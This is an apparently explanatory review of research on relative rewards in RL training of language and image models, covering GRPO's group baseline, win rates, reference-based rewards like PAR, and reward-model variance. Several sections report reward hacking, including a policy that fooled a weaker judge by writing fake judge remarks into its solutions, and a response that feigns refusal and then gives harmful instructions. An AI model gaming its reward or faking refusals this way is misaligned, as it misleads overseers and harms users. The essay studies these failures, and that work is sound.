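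Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out the consequence in November 2026. For a group of K answers, they proved that GRPO's average update (without the division) makes an answer more likely according to

its own reward − 1/(K − 1) × the total reward of the other answers

The second term comes from the baseline, the average over the other K − 1 answers. When each answer is scored separately, the term's average value is the same for every answer, so it has no effect. With a group-dependent reward, the term favors answers that lower the others' rewards. A developer who wants the whole group to do well needs the opposite, a weight of +1 on the others' total. The paper calls this a tournament because each answer's payoff is its lead over the others' average, and these leads always add up to zero.

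The problem is worst with two answers, when the weight is −1. Suppose two answers each have a quality of 0.8, and both earn a bonus of 1 if they differ. Two different answers earn 1.8 each, and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. In both cases the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and the bonus has no effect on training. In larger groups, a bonus that depends on pairs of answers keeps some of its intended strength: a third with four answers and three sevenths with eight, but never as much as half.

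Gao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers that people in many countries gave. A 9-billion-parameter model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers over many tries would match the public's. The reward for an answer was

2 × share of people who gave it − share of the group's other answers that are the same

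Suppose 60 percent of people say yes and 40 percent say no. If the model writes one yes and one no, the yes gets a reward of 1.2 and the no gets 0.8. If it writes two yeses, each gets 0.2, and if it writes two noes, each gets −0.2. GRPO's advantage is nonzero only for the mixed pair, where it always favors yes. The model therefore ends up saying yes every time, although the reward was designed to produce a 60–40 split.

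The same thing happened in the experiment. On questions the model hadn't seen in training, its error (the squared difference between its answer shares and the public's) rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 after GRPO with two answers per question. On 97 percent of the test items, at least nine tenths of the model's answers were the same. Dividing by the standard deviation didn't help, but a baseline from outside the group gave an error of 0.13.

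Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, reduced the error to 0.08. It credits each answer with

K × (mean reward of the group − mean reward of the group without this answer)

In the example, the mixed pair receives a total reward of 2.0, while two yeses receive 0.4 and two noes receive −0.4. Credit based on the total therefore encourages the policy to mix its answers. With only two answers, removing one leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the method estimates the missing part from the rest of the batch. In larger groups, GRPO's error was still higher than Team-GRPO's, at 0.18 with either four or eight answers, compared with 0.07 and 0.08.

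A developer can sometimes get the same result by increasing the bonus. With four answers per prompt, tripling a bonus that both members of a pair share equally gives the correct average update. With two answers, no increase works, because any multiple of the bonus still cancels out. No multiplier works in general when the bonus also depends on each answer's quality, as it does in one popular method.

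That kind of reward did badly in a test of open-ended writing. Before training, the model gave an average of 4.3 distinct answers in ten tries. GRPO with two answers per prompt reduced this to 2.7, and putting more weight on diversity made the drop worse. Team-GRPO raised it to 4.6. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with GRPO answered 23 in seven of ten tries. GRPO's individual answers were better, with an average quality of 9.0, compared with 8.5 for Team-GRPO and 7.6 before training. A developer who wants only one good answer would have no reason to prefer Team-GRPO here, or to reward diversity at all.

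### Why a win rate within the group can't show progress

Win rates also depend on the group, but the tournament does less harm to them. Each comparison between two answers has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate in a group is always one half. In a group with scores of 8, 6 and 4, the win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0, and they stay the same if the policy improves until its answers score 18, 16 and 14. The average of RLRR's ranks is fixed in the same way.

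No update can therefore raise the group's average reward. Training can still improve the policy, because the better answers in each group get positive advantages. This is why Gao and colleagues describe a win rate used alone as harmless, since the developer wants answers that beat the others. If the developer adds the win rate to an ordinary reward, however, GRPO multiplies the win rate's weight by K/(K − 1). With two answers, the weight doubles, because turning a loss into a win raises one answer's reward and lowers the other's.

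The average win rate within a group is always one half, so people monitoring a training run can't use it to tell whether the policy is improving, standing still or getting worse. With an ordinary reward, a rising average at least suggests that something is changing.

Comparing each answer with a fixed reference answer avoids this. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the policy's answer beats a reference answer to the same prompt as the reward. It averages the judge's verdicts over both orders of the two answers, so an answer identical to the reference gets exactly one half. As the policy improves, its average reward can rise toward 1. The judge still compares two answers, but an answer's reward doesn't depend on what else the policy writes.

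Once the policy wins nearly every comparison against a fixed reference answer, further improvement barely raises the reward. The developer then has to choose a stronger reference, and win rates against it are not comparable with win rates against the old one.

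## Do relative rewards reduce reward hacking?

Relative rewards can reduce reward hacking, mainly by limiting the effect of any one faulty score. They can also speed it up, because a judge who must pick a winner may reward differences unrelated to quality. The best results come from rewards that compare an answer with a fixed reference and level off once the answer scores well above it.

### Four scores that differ in the third decimal place

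Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, tiny gaps between scores can produce large advantages. Suppose a reward model scores four images for one prompt 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as for scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gaps between the scores may be noise, but the policy trains on them as if they were large differences in quality.

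Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking in image generators. They used GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with reward models that score one image at a time. With a reward model called UnifiedReward, scores rose while the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. With another, HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160, while the scores kept rising. HPSv2's scores were also closer together within each group, which fits the explanation.

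Their method, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with win rates. The policy makes eight images for each prompt, and a judge model compares every pair. The extra comparisons raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

The table shows two results for each kind of reward. The first is Gemini 2.5 Pro's assessment of how well images matched the details of 600 prompts. The second is the average score from ImageReward, a model of image quality that was not used in training.

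| Reward in training | Match to the prompt | ImageReward score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 1.38 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from a judge that compares images | 69.5 | 1.44 |

The fourth row is the most informative because it keeps UnifiedReward and changes only how training uses its scores. Wang and colleagues report that this change greatly reduced the drift toward dark images. Slower learning can't easily explain the improvement, since this policy's images ended with a higher UnifiedReward score (3.20) than those of the policy trained directly on the scores (3.14).

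However, Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.8 points in matching the prompt, and only 0.7 of those points came from switching from scores to win rates. The rest came with the new judge, which may simply be better at noticing mistakes. Some of the largest gains were in rendering written text and in prompts that require logical reasoning.

The evidence on hacking itself is mostly the sample images that Wang and colleagues show. Their independent quality measures did not detect the problem. ImageReward, for instance, gave both the oversaturated and the dark images higher scores than the starting model's images.

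### Win rates don't remove the amplification

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than the original scores. That can't be the full explanation, because GRPO divides by the spread. For example, four images with scores of 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704 have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. GRPO gives the images the same advantages whether it uses the scores or the win rates: −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

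A judge that must pick a winner also gives near-equal images widely separated scores. In a group of eight, if the verdicts are consistent, the best image gets an advantage of +1.53 and the worst gets −1.53, whether the images are almost identical or very different.

Win rates limit the effect of an outlier, as ranks did in *From Absolute to Relative*. Suppose seven images score very close to 0.70 and the eighth scores 0.75 because of a quirk in the reward model. The eighth image's advantage is about +2.65 when computed from scores, but +1.53 when computed from win rates.

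Noise alone also can't explain why the images became darker. If the small differences in score were random, dark images would win about as often as light ones, and the updates would largely cancel out over many prompts. A steady drift requires a reward model that consistently scores dark images higher, at least slightly. When the images are otherwise equally good, GRPO's division makes this slight advantage count as much as a large one. Win rates calculated from the same scores have the same effect.

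To test robustness, Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10 percent of the judge's verdicts, which lowered the match to the prompt by only 1.5 points. This suggests the method tolerates random mistakes, but it gives little evidence of how the method handles a consistent bias.

A more direct remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The four near-identical images would then have advantages between −0.0015 and +0.0015, so the group would barely affect training. None of the ablations in *Pref-GRPO* tests this, so it isn't clear that win rates are better than dropping the division.

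### Training a reward model on ties

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) pushed the scores from a reward model for videos closer together, and training improved. If closely clustered scores cause hacking, this change should have made hacking worse.

People marked single videos as pass or fail on criteria such as whether the movement was physically plausible. These labels were then converted into comparisons in which every passing video beats every failing one, even when the videos come from different prompts. One reward model was trained only on these comparisons, while another was also trained on ties between passing videos, which make their scores more similar.

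Training a reward model without ties does not limit the score gaps among good videos. A video with a feature that the model happens to score highly can score far above others that are just as good, and the policy will learn to produce that feature. Suppose three good videos score 9, 6 and 6 and a bad one scores 3. The first gets an advantage of +1.41, while the other two good ones get 0. If training on ties moves all three good videos to 7, each gets an advantage of +0.58 and the bad one gets −1.73. The policy then learns from all three good videos instead of only the one that may have scored well by accident.

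Lian and colleagues used each reward model to train the video generator HunyuanVideo with a version of GRPO. The table gives two automatic measures of the results.

| Reward model | Realism of people | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Trained without ties | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Trained with ties | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Trained with ties and a pass/fail penalty | 0.883 | 0.115 |

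All three reward models were about 78 percent accurate, but adding ties roughly doubled the improvement in realism and made the improvement in motion quality much larger.

The two papers are compatible if most groups contain both good and bad videos. In such a group, the gap between good and bad largely determines the standard deviation, so small gaps among the good videos produce only small differences in advantage. In a group where every video is good, dividing by the standard deviation would magnify those small gaps. Clustered scores are therefore a problem mainly when no answer in the group is clearly worse than the rest.

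The last row shows a less helpful way of compressing the scores. Lian and colleagues added a penalty that trained the reward model to classify videos as pass or fail, which reduced the average gap between the scores of passing and failing videos from 3.72 to 2.97. They conclude that a reward model needs a wide margin between good and bad videos. But GRPO's division would cancel the effect of shrinking every gap by the same factor, so the damage more likely came from a change in the relative sizes of the gaps.

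### A pairwise judge that was easier to fool

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which relative judgments made reward hacking worse. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

In the baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. The policy soon learned to fool the judge, and the reward rose while accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of the policy's solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or another participant.

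The researchers then showed the judge two solutions to the same problem. The one it chose earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. They hoped a correct solution would make the flaws in an incorrect one easier to see. Instead, the policy hacked this reward faster than it had hacked the baseline with the same number of judgments. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was choosing solutions for reasons other than correctness.

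This was one preliminary experiment. It had no separate validation problems, and the researchers didn't analyze the solutions in detail.

A simple calculation makes their explanation plausible. If the policy solves 70 percent of problems, no more than 42 percent of pairs will contain one correct and one incorrect solution. In the other pairs, correctness can't decide the winner, so the judge has to use something else, such as confidence or layout. When both solutions are wrong, one of them still earns the full reward, whereas a judge that reads solutions one at a time can reject both. Tripathi and colleagues' finding that style sways comparisons more than ratings also supports the explanation.

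The paper's main method, debate, also gives the judge a second text, but with better results. The policy also plays a critic, who argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is correct. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7 percent, against 72.6 percent for the baseline. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, while the baseline's fell.

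In a debate, the judge gets extra information but still answers an absolute question. This suggests that the forced choice, rather than the presence of a second text, caused the problem in the pairwise experiment. But debate had its own hacking problem. Without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time, so the researchers capped the length of replies.

### Winning while still being unsafe

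*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a harmful response could win a comparison on safety. One response to a dangerous request opens by refusing, then provides the instructions anyway. Another provides them immediately. The first may win, though neither is acceptable. If every response in a group is harmful, the false refusal could have a win rate of 1.

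Switching to an absolute safety score would not solve this on its own, because GRPO would subtract the group's low average and the false refusal would still get a positive advantage. But the developer could see from the scores that the whole group was unsafe, and could then withhold positive advantages from responses below a minimum score.

### Groups of answers that nobody compared

The same paper describes a less visible weakness of comparisons. Under a KL penalty, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't harm the ideal policy, but adding it to only some of them does.

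Suppose a developer collects helpful answers and refusals for the same prompts, but judges compare helpful answers only with each other and refusals only with each other. Adding 1 to the score of every helpful answer and subtracting 1 from the score of every refusal would leave the training loss unchanged. But with a KL weight β of 0.5, it would multiply the policy's odds of giving a helpful answer over a refusal by e^4, or about 55.

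Monteiro Paes and colleagues list other ways this could happen. For instance, judges might never compare answers that use a web search with answers from memory. Or a developer might have an AI label the easy pairs and people label the hard ones, with no comparisons connecting the two sets of answers.

They define the error in a reward as the learned reward minus the true one, and prove that it affects the policy through the factor e^(error/β). The same error therefore distorts the policy more when the penalty β is weaker. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The starting model is equally likely to write either, and the reward model overrates the bad answer by 2.

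| β | Chance of the good answer, training on the true reward | Chance of the good answer, training on the learned reward | Average true reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |

The odds of the bad answer grow exponentially as β falls, but the loss in true reward levels off because it can't exceed 1 here. According to the paper's abstract, the loss grows exponentially too. In cases like this one, that can hold only until the policy gives the bad answer nearly every time.

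Monteiro Paes and colleagues blame the Bradley-Terry model and propose collecting the strength of each preference. That wouldn't solve the problem in their own example, because judges could record exactly how much better one refusal is than another without indicating how refusals compare with helpful answers. A modest number of comparisons between the two groups would determine the offset between their scores, and so would rating both on a common scale. Lian and colleagues' pass/fail labels similarly made videos from different prompts comparable, because a passing video ranks above a failing one whatever the prompt.

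The problem is therefore a gap in the data, which a developer can look for and fill. The paper reports no experiments on hacking, so it doesn't show how large these offsets become in practice. A reward model may generalize well enough from other prompts to keep the offsets small.

### A ceiling measured from a reference answer

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a reward that is relative but doesn't depend on the policy's other answers. They call it Preference as Reward (PAR), and calculate it as

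reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of the answer − score of a reference answer))

The reference answer comes from the model as it was at the start of training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the formula gives the chance that the new answer would beat the reference. PAR is therefore a win rate against a fixed model, like the reward in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, but it uses a standard reward model that scores the two answers separately.

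| Lead over the reference answer | Reward | Extra reward for one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 |

The ceiling of 1 limits what the policy can gain from a flaw in the reward model. An answer that scores 40 points above the reference earns hardly more than one that scores 5 points above. Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's predicted chance of winning tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 80 percent and became less reliable beyond that. The curve flattens roughly where higher scores stop being good evidence of higher quality.

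Centring, or subtracting the reference score, puts the steep part of the curve where the policy starts. Without it, answers scoring 8 and 6 would get rewards of 0.9997 and 0.9975, so training would barely favour the better one. With centring, if the reference answer scores 6, they get 0.88 and 0.50. Centring also removes any constant that the reward model adds to all the scores for a prompt. In the experiments, one reference answer worked about as well as ten, but leaving out the centring gave much worse results.

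Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other ways of transforming a reward. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts rewards. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, adjusted for length.

| Transformation of the score | Bounded? | Uses reference answers? | Win rate |
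|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 0.1% |
| Standard deviations from a running mean | No | No | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | Only around a moving mean | No | 0% |
| Logarithm of a formula like PAR's | Above, not below | Yes | 47.6% |
| Position between the running minimum and maximum | Yes | No | 67.0% |
| PAR | Yes | Yes | 70.8% |

With the untransformed reward, the trained model lost almost every comparison with the version from before training. When asked for help with slides about chip design in aerospace, it produced a meaningless string of technical and cosmic words.

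Most of PAR's advantage over the raw score seems to come from its bounds. Range normalization, in the fifth row, is bounded but uses no reference answer, and it came within four points of PAR. The logarithmic version uses reference answers but has no lower limit, and it finished slightly below the starting model. Clipping probably failed because its limits rose with the policy's average score. Fu and colleagues also reduced hacking by putting a fixed ceiling on the raw score, which is an absolute reward.

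Measuring rewards relative to a reference seems to help more when training runs longer. In a second pass through the data, the win rate of the range-normalized version fell, while PAR's stayed high.

The contrast with the raw score would probably be smaller in a well-tuned run. The main experiments used a very weak KL penalty, and Fu and colleagues found that a stronger one also improved the win rate. They acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a model's best performance during training. Its main benefit is that performance stays high for longer, so a developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

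PAR helped less under GRPO, and not consistently. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under the raw reward fell from about 68 to 52 percent during training, while the PAR version finished near 62 percent. With Qwen3-4B, the raw reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84 percent versus 81. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR mainly stabilizes the critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

GRPO's division may also undo the effect of the ceiling. Suppose four answers score 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 points above the reference. PAR gives them nearly identical rewards, from 0.993 to 0.998, but GRPO stretches these into advantages from −1.53 to +1.11. The policy then learns again from differences in the range where the reward model is least reliable.

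### Preferences without a single score

A general preference model compares two answers directly instead of giving each one its own score, so it can represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The version in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) represents an answer as a set of arrows, each in its own plane. Within a plane, the preference between two answers depends on the angle between their arrows and on which arrow is further counterclockwise. If there is one plane with a weight of 1, and answers A, B and C have arrows of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart, each would win about 70 percent of its comparisons with the next, forming a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. The full model adds up the preferences from several planes, with weights that depend on the prompt.

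Umer and colleagues used three planes, which came to correspond roughly to contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity and accuracy against fluency. In each plane, their training method compares each answer with the rest of its group and converts the results to standard deviations from the group's mean. It then adds up each answer's values across the planes. If the differences between answers start to concentrate in one plane, a monitor reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

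They argue that this resists hacking along a single dimension. An answer that gains on verbosity but loses on accuracy and safety will get a lower advantage than a balanced answer, provided its weighted losses are larger than its weighted gain. This is true, but it follows directly from adding up the parts. They compare this with a single score that already ranks the hacked answer higher, but a single score calculated as the same weighted sum would resist the hack equally well. The argument therefore supports measuring several qualities, not relative rewards in particular. The method also doesn't protect against an answer that the model wrongly scores highly on every dimension.

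The experimental results for general preference models are mixed. Umer and colleagues trained a general preference model and a Bradley-Terry model on the same preference data, then used each to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows results for the larger reward models, measured against GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended responses. SPPO and GPO are older methods that train in rounds.

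| Training method | Reward model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Bradley-Terry | 40.9% | 42.6% | 1,948 |
| SPPO | General preference | 41.6% | 39.5% | 2,385 |
| GPO | Bradley-Terry | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| GPO | General preference | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |
| GRPO | Bradley-Terry | 40.5% | 41.9% | 1,893 |
| Umer and colleagues' method | General preference | 48.3% | 56.5% | 1,600 |

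With both older methods, switching to the general preference model made answers longer and raised the ordinary win rate, but lowered the length-adjusted win rate. The same happened with smaller reward models. This suggests that the policy was exploiting a preference for long answers, and that a general preference model can be easier to exploit than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. One possible reason is that a more flexible model can fit the same comparisons in more ways, including wrong ones.

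The new method did much better than GRPO with a Bradley-Terry model and gave shorter answers. But that comparison changes both the reward model and the training method. Since the general preference model did poorly with the older methods, much of the gain probably comes from how the new method uses it, including the monitor and the separate rescaling of each plane.

### Which part of being relative helps

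A fixed reference is the most useful relative element in these experiments. It removes arbitrary constants from the scores and lets the developer set a ceiling on the reward near the point where the reward model stops being reliable. The ceiling doesn't have to be relative, though, and it seems to reduce reward hacking more than the reference does.

Forcing a judge to choose between equally good or equally bad answers does the most harm, because a slight bias then decides the winner. Letting the judge declare a tie avoids this. GRPO similarly magnifies small gaps in score when it divides by the group's standard deviation, and dropping that division avoids the problem.

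Another weakness of win rates within a group is that their average is always one half, even when every image has become too dark.

With GRPO, the evidence favors a bounded reward that compares each answer with a fixed reference, without dividing by the standard deviation. It also favors a separate absolute check for requirements such as safety. None of these papers tested this combination. The judge would be the weakest part, because the policy can still learn to exploit a bias that favors its answers over the reference until the reward levels off.

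## Which rewards carry over to new prompts, policies and people?

In Bavard and colleagues' experiments, people learned relative values and then chose badly when options appeared in new combinations. A reward model can fail in a similar way outside its training data. Adding ratings to that data seems to help with unfamiliar prompts, and ratings can also supply the common zero point that some decisions need. How fast a new policy learns depends partly on how far apart the reward model scores that policy's answers, which accuracy doesn't measure. For new people and situations, a developer wants rewards to depend somewhat on context.

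### One model, two kinds of judgment

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a single reward model on comparisons and ratings together.

Their network turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, and two simple formulas, called heads, turn that list into scores. The first head gives one overall score and learns from comparisons. The second predicts ratings for separate qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training minimizes

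Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons + squared error on the ratings

Because both heads read the same list, each kind of judgment shapes the information available to the other head.

Zhang and colleagues prove that accurate scores imply accurate preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, an error in the gap between two scores changes the predicted chance of a preference by at most a quarter of that error. If the gap is wrong by 0.4, the predicted chance is wrong by at most 10 percentage points. But a model can predict preferences accurately even when its scores are wrong. If the true scores are 8 and 6 and the model gives 3 and 1, it predicts the preference perfectly although both scores are wrong by 5.

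They also prove that, with enough data, joint training reduces the error of both heads, and that a high score from the first head guarantees a minimum average score from the second. This guarantee covers only the ratings the second head predicts, which may differ from the ratings people would give. An answer that exploits a flaw in the shared list of numbers could score well on both heads.

### The test on unfamiliar prompts

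For the main test, the researchers trained small, 2-billion-parameter reward models on 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork80K dataset. The joint model also learned from human ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset. The researchers kept only rated answers that also appeared in the comparison data, so the ratings added labels but no new text.

They then tested each reward model on prompts from a different collection, both by training a policy with it and, separately, by using it to pick the best of up to 405 answers to a prompt. A larger reward model, trained on the new collection, judged the results in place of people.

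Two reward models from earlier research each failed one of the tests. With one that also learns to generate text, quality rose during policy training but fell as the reward model chose among more answers. With the other, which scores length separately, quality fell during policy training but rose as the model chose among more answers. With the joint model, quality kept rising in both tests and ended highest. Its first head alone did about as well as the average of both heads, so the ratings seem to have helped mainly by changing what the network learned.

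Averaging the scores of two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for ratings, was less reliable. It worked in policy training but did worse than the comparison model alone at choosing among many answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the rating model, which was weak because it had little data.

How much joint training reduced hacking also depended on the size of the reward model. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, even the one trained only on comparisons showed no clear hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, though the joint model still did better.

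The ratings may have helped because they were absolute or because they described several qualities. Zhang and colleagues give the second explanation, arguing that a policy can't easily raise its ratings on all the qualities at once by cheating. A model trained on comparisons plus a single overall rating would help separate the two explanations, but the main experiments don't include one.

### How a 7B model beat a 70B one

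Training on comparisons improved the rating head too. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ratings alone, and it scored 66.0 on RewardBench and 52.0 on RM-Bench, where guessing would give about 50. Adding 40,000 comparisons raised the rating head's scores to 79.9 and 64.4.

They then added a small network that sets how much each quality counts for a given prompt, and trained it on the comparisons. The table compares the result with a much larger model trained on the same set of about 20,000 rated answers.

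| RewardBench category | Joint model, 7B | Llama-3-70B-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0 | 91.3 |
| Hard chat | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| Safety | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| Reasoning | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| Average | 89.0 | 88.8 |

The smaller model won by 0.2 points overall because of its lead on ordinary chat, though it lost on safety and reasoning. That is practically a tie, which is still a good result against a model ten times the size. Ratings are expensive, and a developer who has only a few can apparently get much more out of them by adding ordinary comparisons.

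### Reward models in dispute

A reward model's high benchmark score may not carry over to other prompts. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched for cases where reward models disagree. They rewrote prompts from six public benchmarks to make it less likely that the reward models had seen them, and collected five answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For every two of the ten reward models, they selected the ten pairs of answers on which the models differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged all 450 pairs.

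The best reward model agreed with the judge in 91.6 percent of its disputes, and the worst, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, in 24.9 percent. The ranking differed considerably from that on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, where the Skywork model placed far higher.

A reward model with an agreement rate of 24.9 percent may still be right most of the time. When two models prefer different answers, the judge can agree with only one of them, so the rates should average about 50 percent, and they do. Like a win rate, each model's rate depends on its rivals, and would rise if Luo and colleagues added some bad reward models. The test is good for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but not for estimating how often a model will fail on typical new prompts.

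### Decisions that need a common zero

RewardBench and the test by Luo and colleagues both check whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, but some decisions require more than that ability.

Suppose an assistant writes three draft replies to each of two questions. The table shows how much better or worse each draft is than replying "I don't know".

| Question | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Right decision |
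|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +4 | +4.5 | Send the third draft |
| B | −3 | −2 | −1.5 | Admit ignorance |

The drafts rank in the same order, with the same gaps between them, for both questions, so no number of comparisons among them would distinguish question A from question B. A developer who knows only the ranking would send the third draft both times.

Deciding when to stop revising raises the same problem. The rule "revise until the draft is good enough" requires a common zero, a standard that means the same thing for every question. The rule "revise until the next improvement isn't worth the time" requires only a unit, so that the developer can weigh a gain of 0.5 against the time another revision takes, but a ranking provides neither a zero nor a unit. Choosing which answers a human expert should check also requires a common zero, because the expert should check the worst answers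 across all prompts.

A developer can cover the choice between answering and declining by including "I don't know" among the answers that judges compare. Ratings are more general, but only if raters apply the scale the same way to every prompt.

In Zhang and colleagues' joint model, only the rating head might have a zero point that means the same thing for every prompt, because the other head learns from comparisons, like a standard reward model. A developer could therefore use the comparison head to choose among answers and the rating head to decide whether any of them is good enough. The published tests don't show whether the rating head's scores are comparable across prompts, because they only compare answers to the same prompt.

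### Accurate rewards that slow training

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be poor for training a particular policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for answers the policy is likely to write. For a given prompt, it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy.

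Suppose three answers deserve scores of 8, 6 and 4, but a reward model gives them 6.01, 6 and 5.99. The model ranks them correctly, but after an algorithm subtracts the mean, the best answer's advantage is 0.01 instead of 2, so the policy's updates are 200 times smaller.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

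Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to both the learned reward and the true one. Low variance makes the first updates small, and the proof shows that it also keeps later updates from growing quickly.

They prove two more results for a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for every answer. First, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer far above the rest. Second, which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different excellent answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first excellent answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the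 first reward model and almost nothing from the second, which gives nearly all of its answers the same score.

### Experiments with seven rewards

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by shrinking ArmoRM's scores on half of the prompts. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The table shows four of the seven rewards.

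| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Training on one of the learned reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward, but only for roughly the first pass through the prompts. With learned reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Policies trained on accurate rewards also moved less from the starting model to reach a given quality.

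Halfway through the first pass, the correlation with the rise in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.40 for accuracy, and 0.94 for an average of the two. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. In two repeats with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation for variance alone fell to 0.41 and 0.26, so variance is useful but a weak guide by itself.

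Razin and colleagues rescaled each reward so that its variance across all prompts and answers was 1, so each variance in the table is roughly the share of the reward's variation that lies between answers to the same prompt. For the true reward, that share is only about a quarter, and the rest is variation between prompts. Differences between prompts could help a developer decide whether to answer at all, but policy training discards them when it subtracts a baseline. By this measure, an absolute reward can therefore look less useful for training partly because it contains information that the training algorithm doesn't use.

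A second set of experiments used public reward models with several policies, all with about 1 billion parameters. The table shows the rise in true reward for three of the policies.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
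| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score was the best choice for only one of the three policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B worked best for Llama 3.2, despite scoring 16 points lower than the top scorer, and worst for the Instruct version. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward.

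### How much does dividing by the spread repair?

Razin and colleagues made their most striking example, the shrunken reward, by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. They trained the policy with RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other answers but doesn't divide by the group's spread. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so it would turn 6.01, 6 and 5.99 into the same advantages as 8, 6 and 4. This division cancels any such factor, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so the shrunken reward is much less of a problem for GRPO than for algorithms like RLOO.

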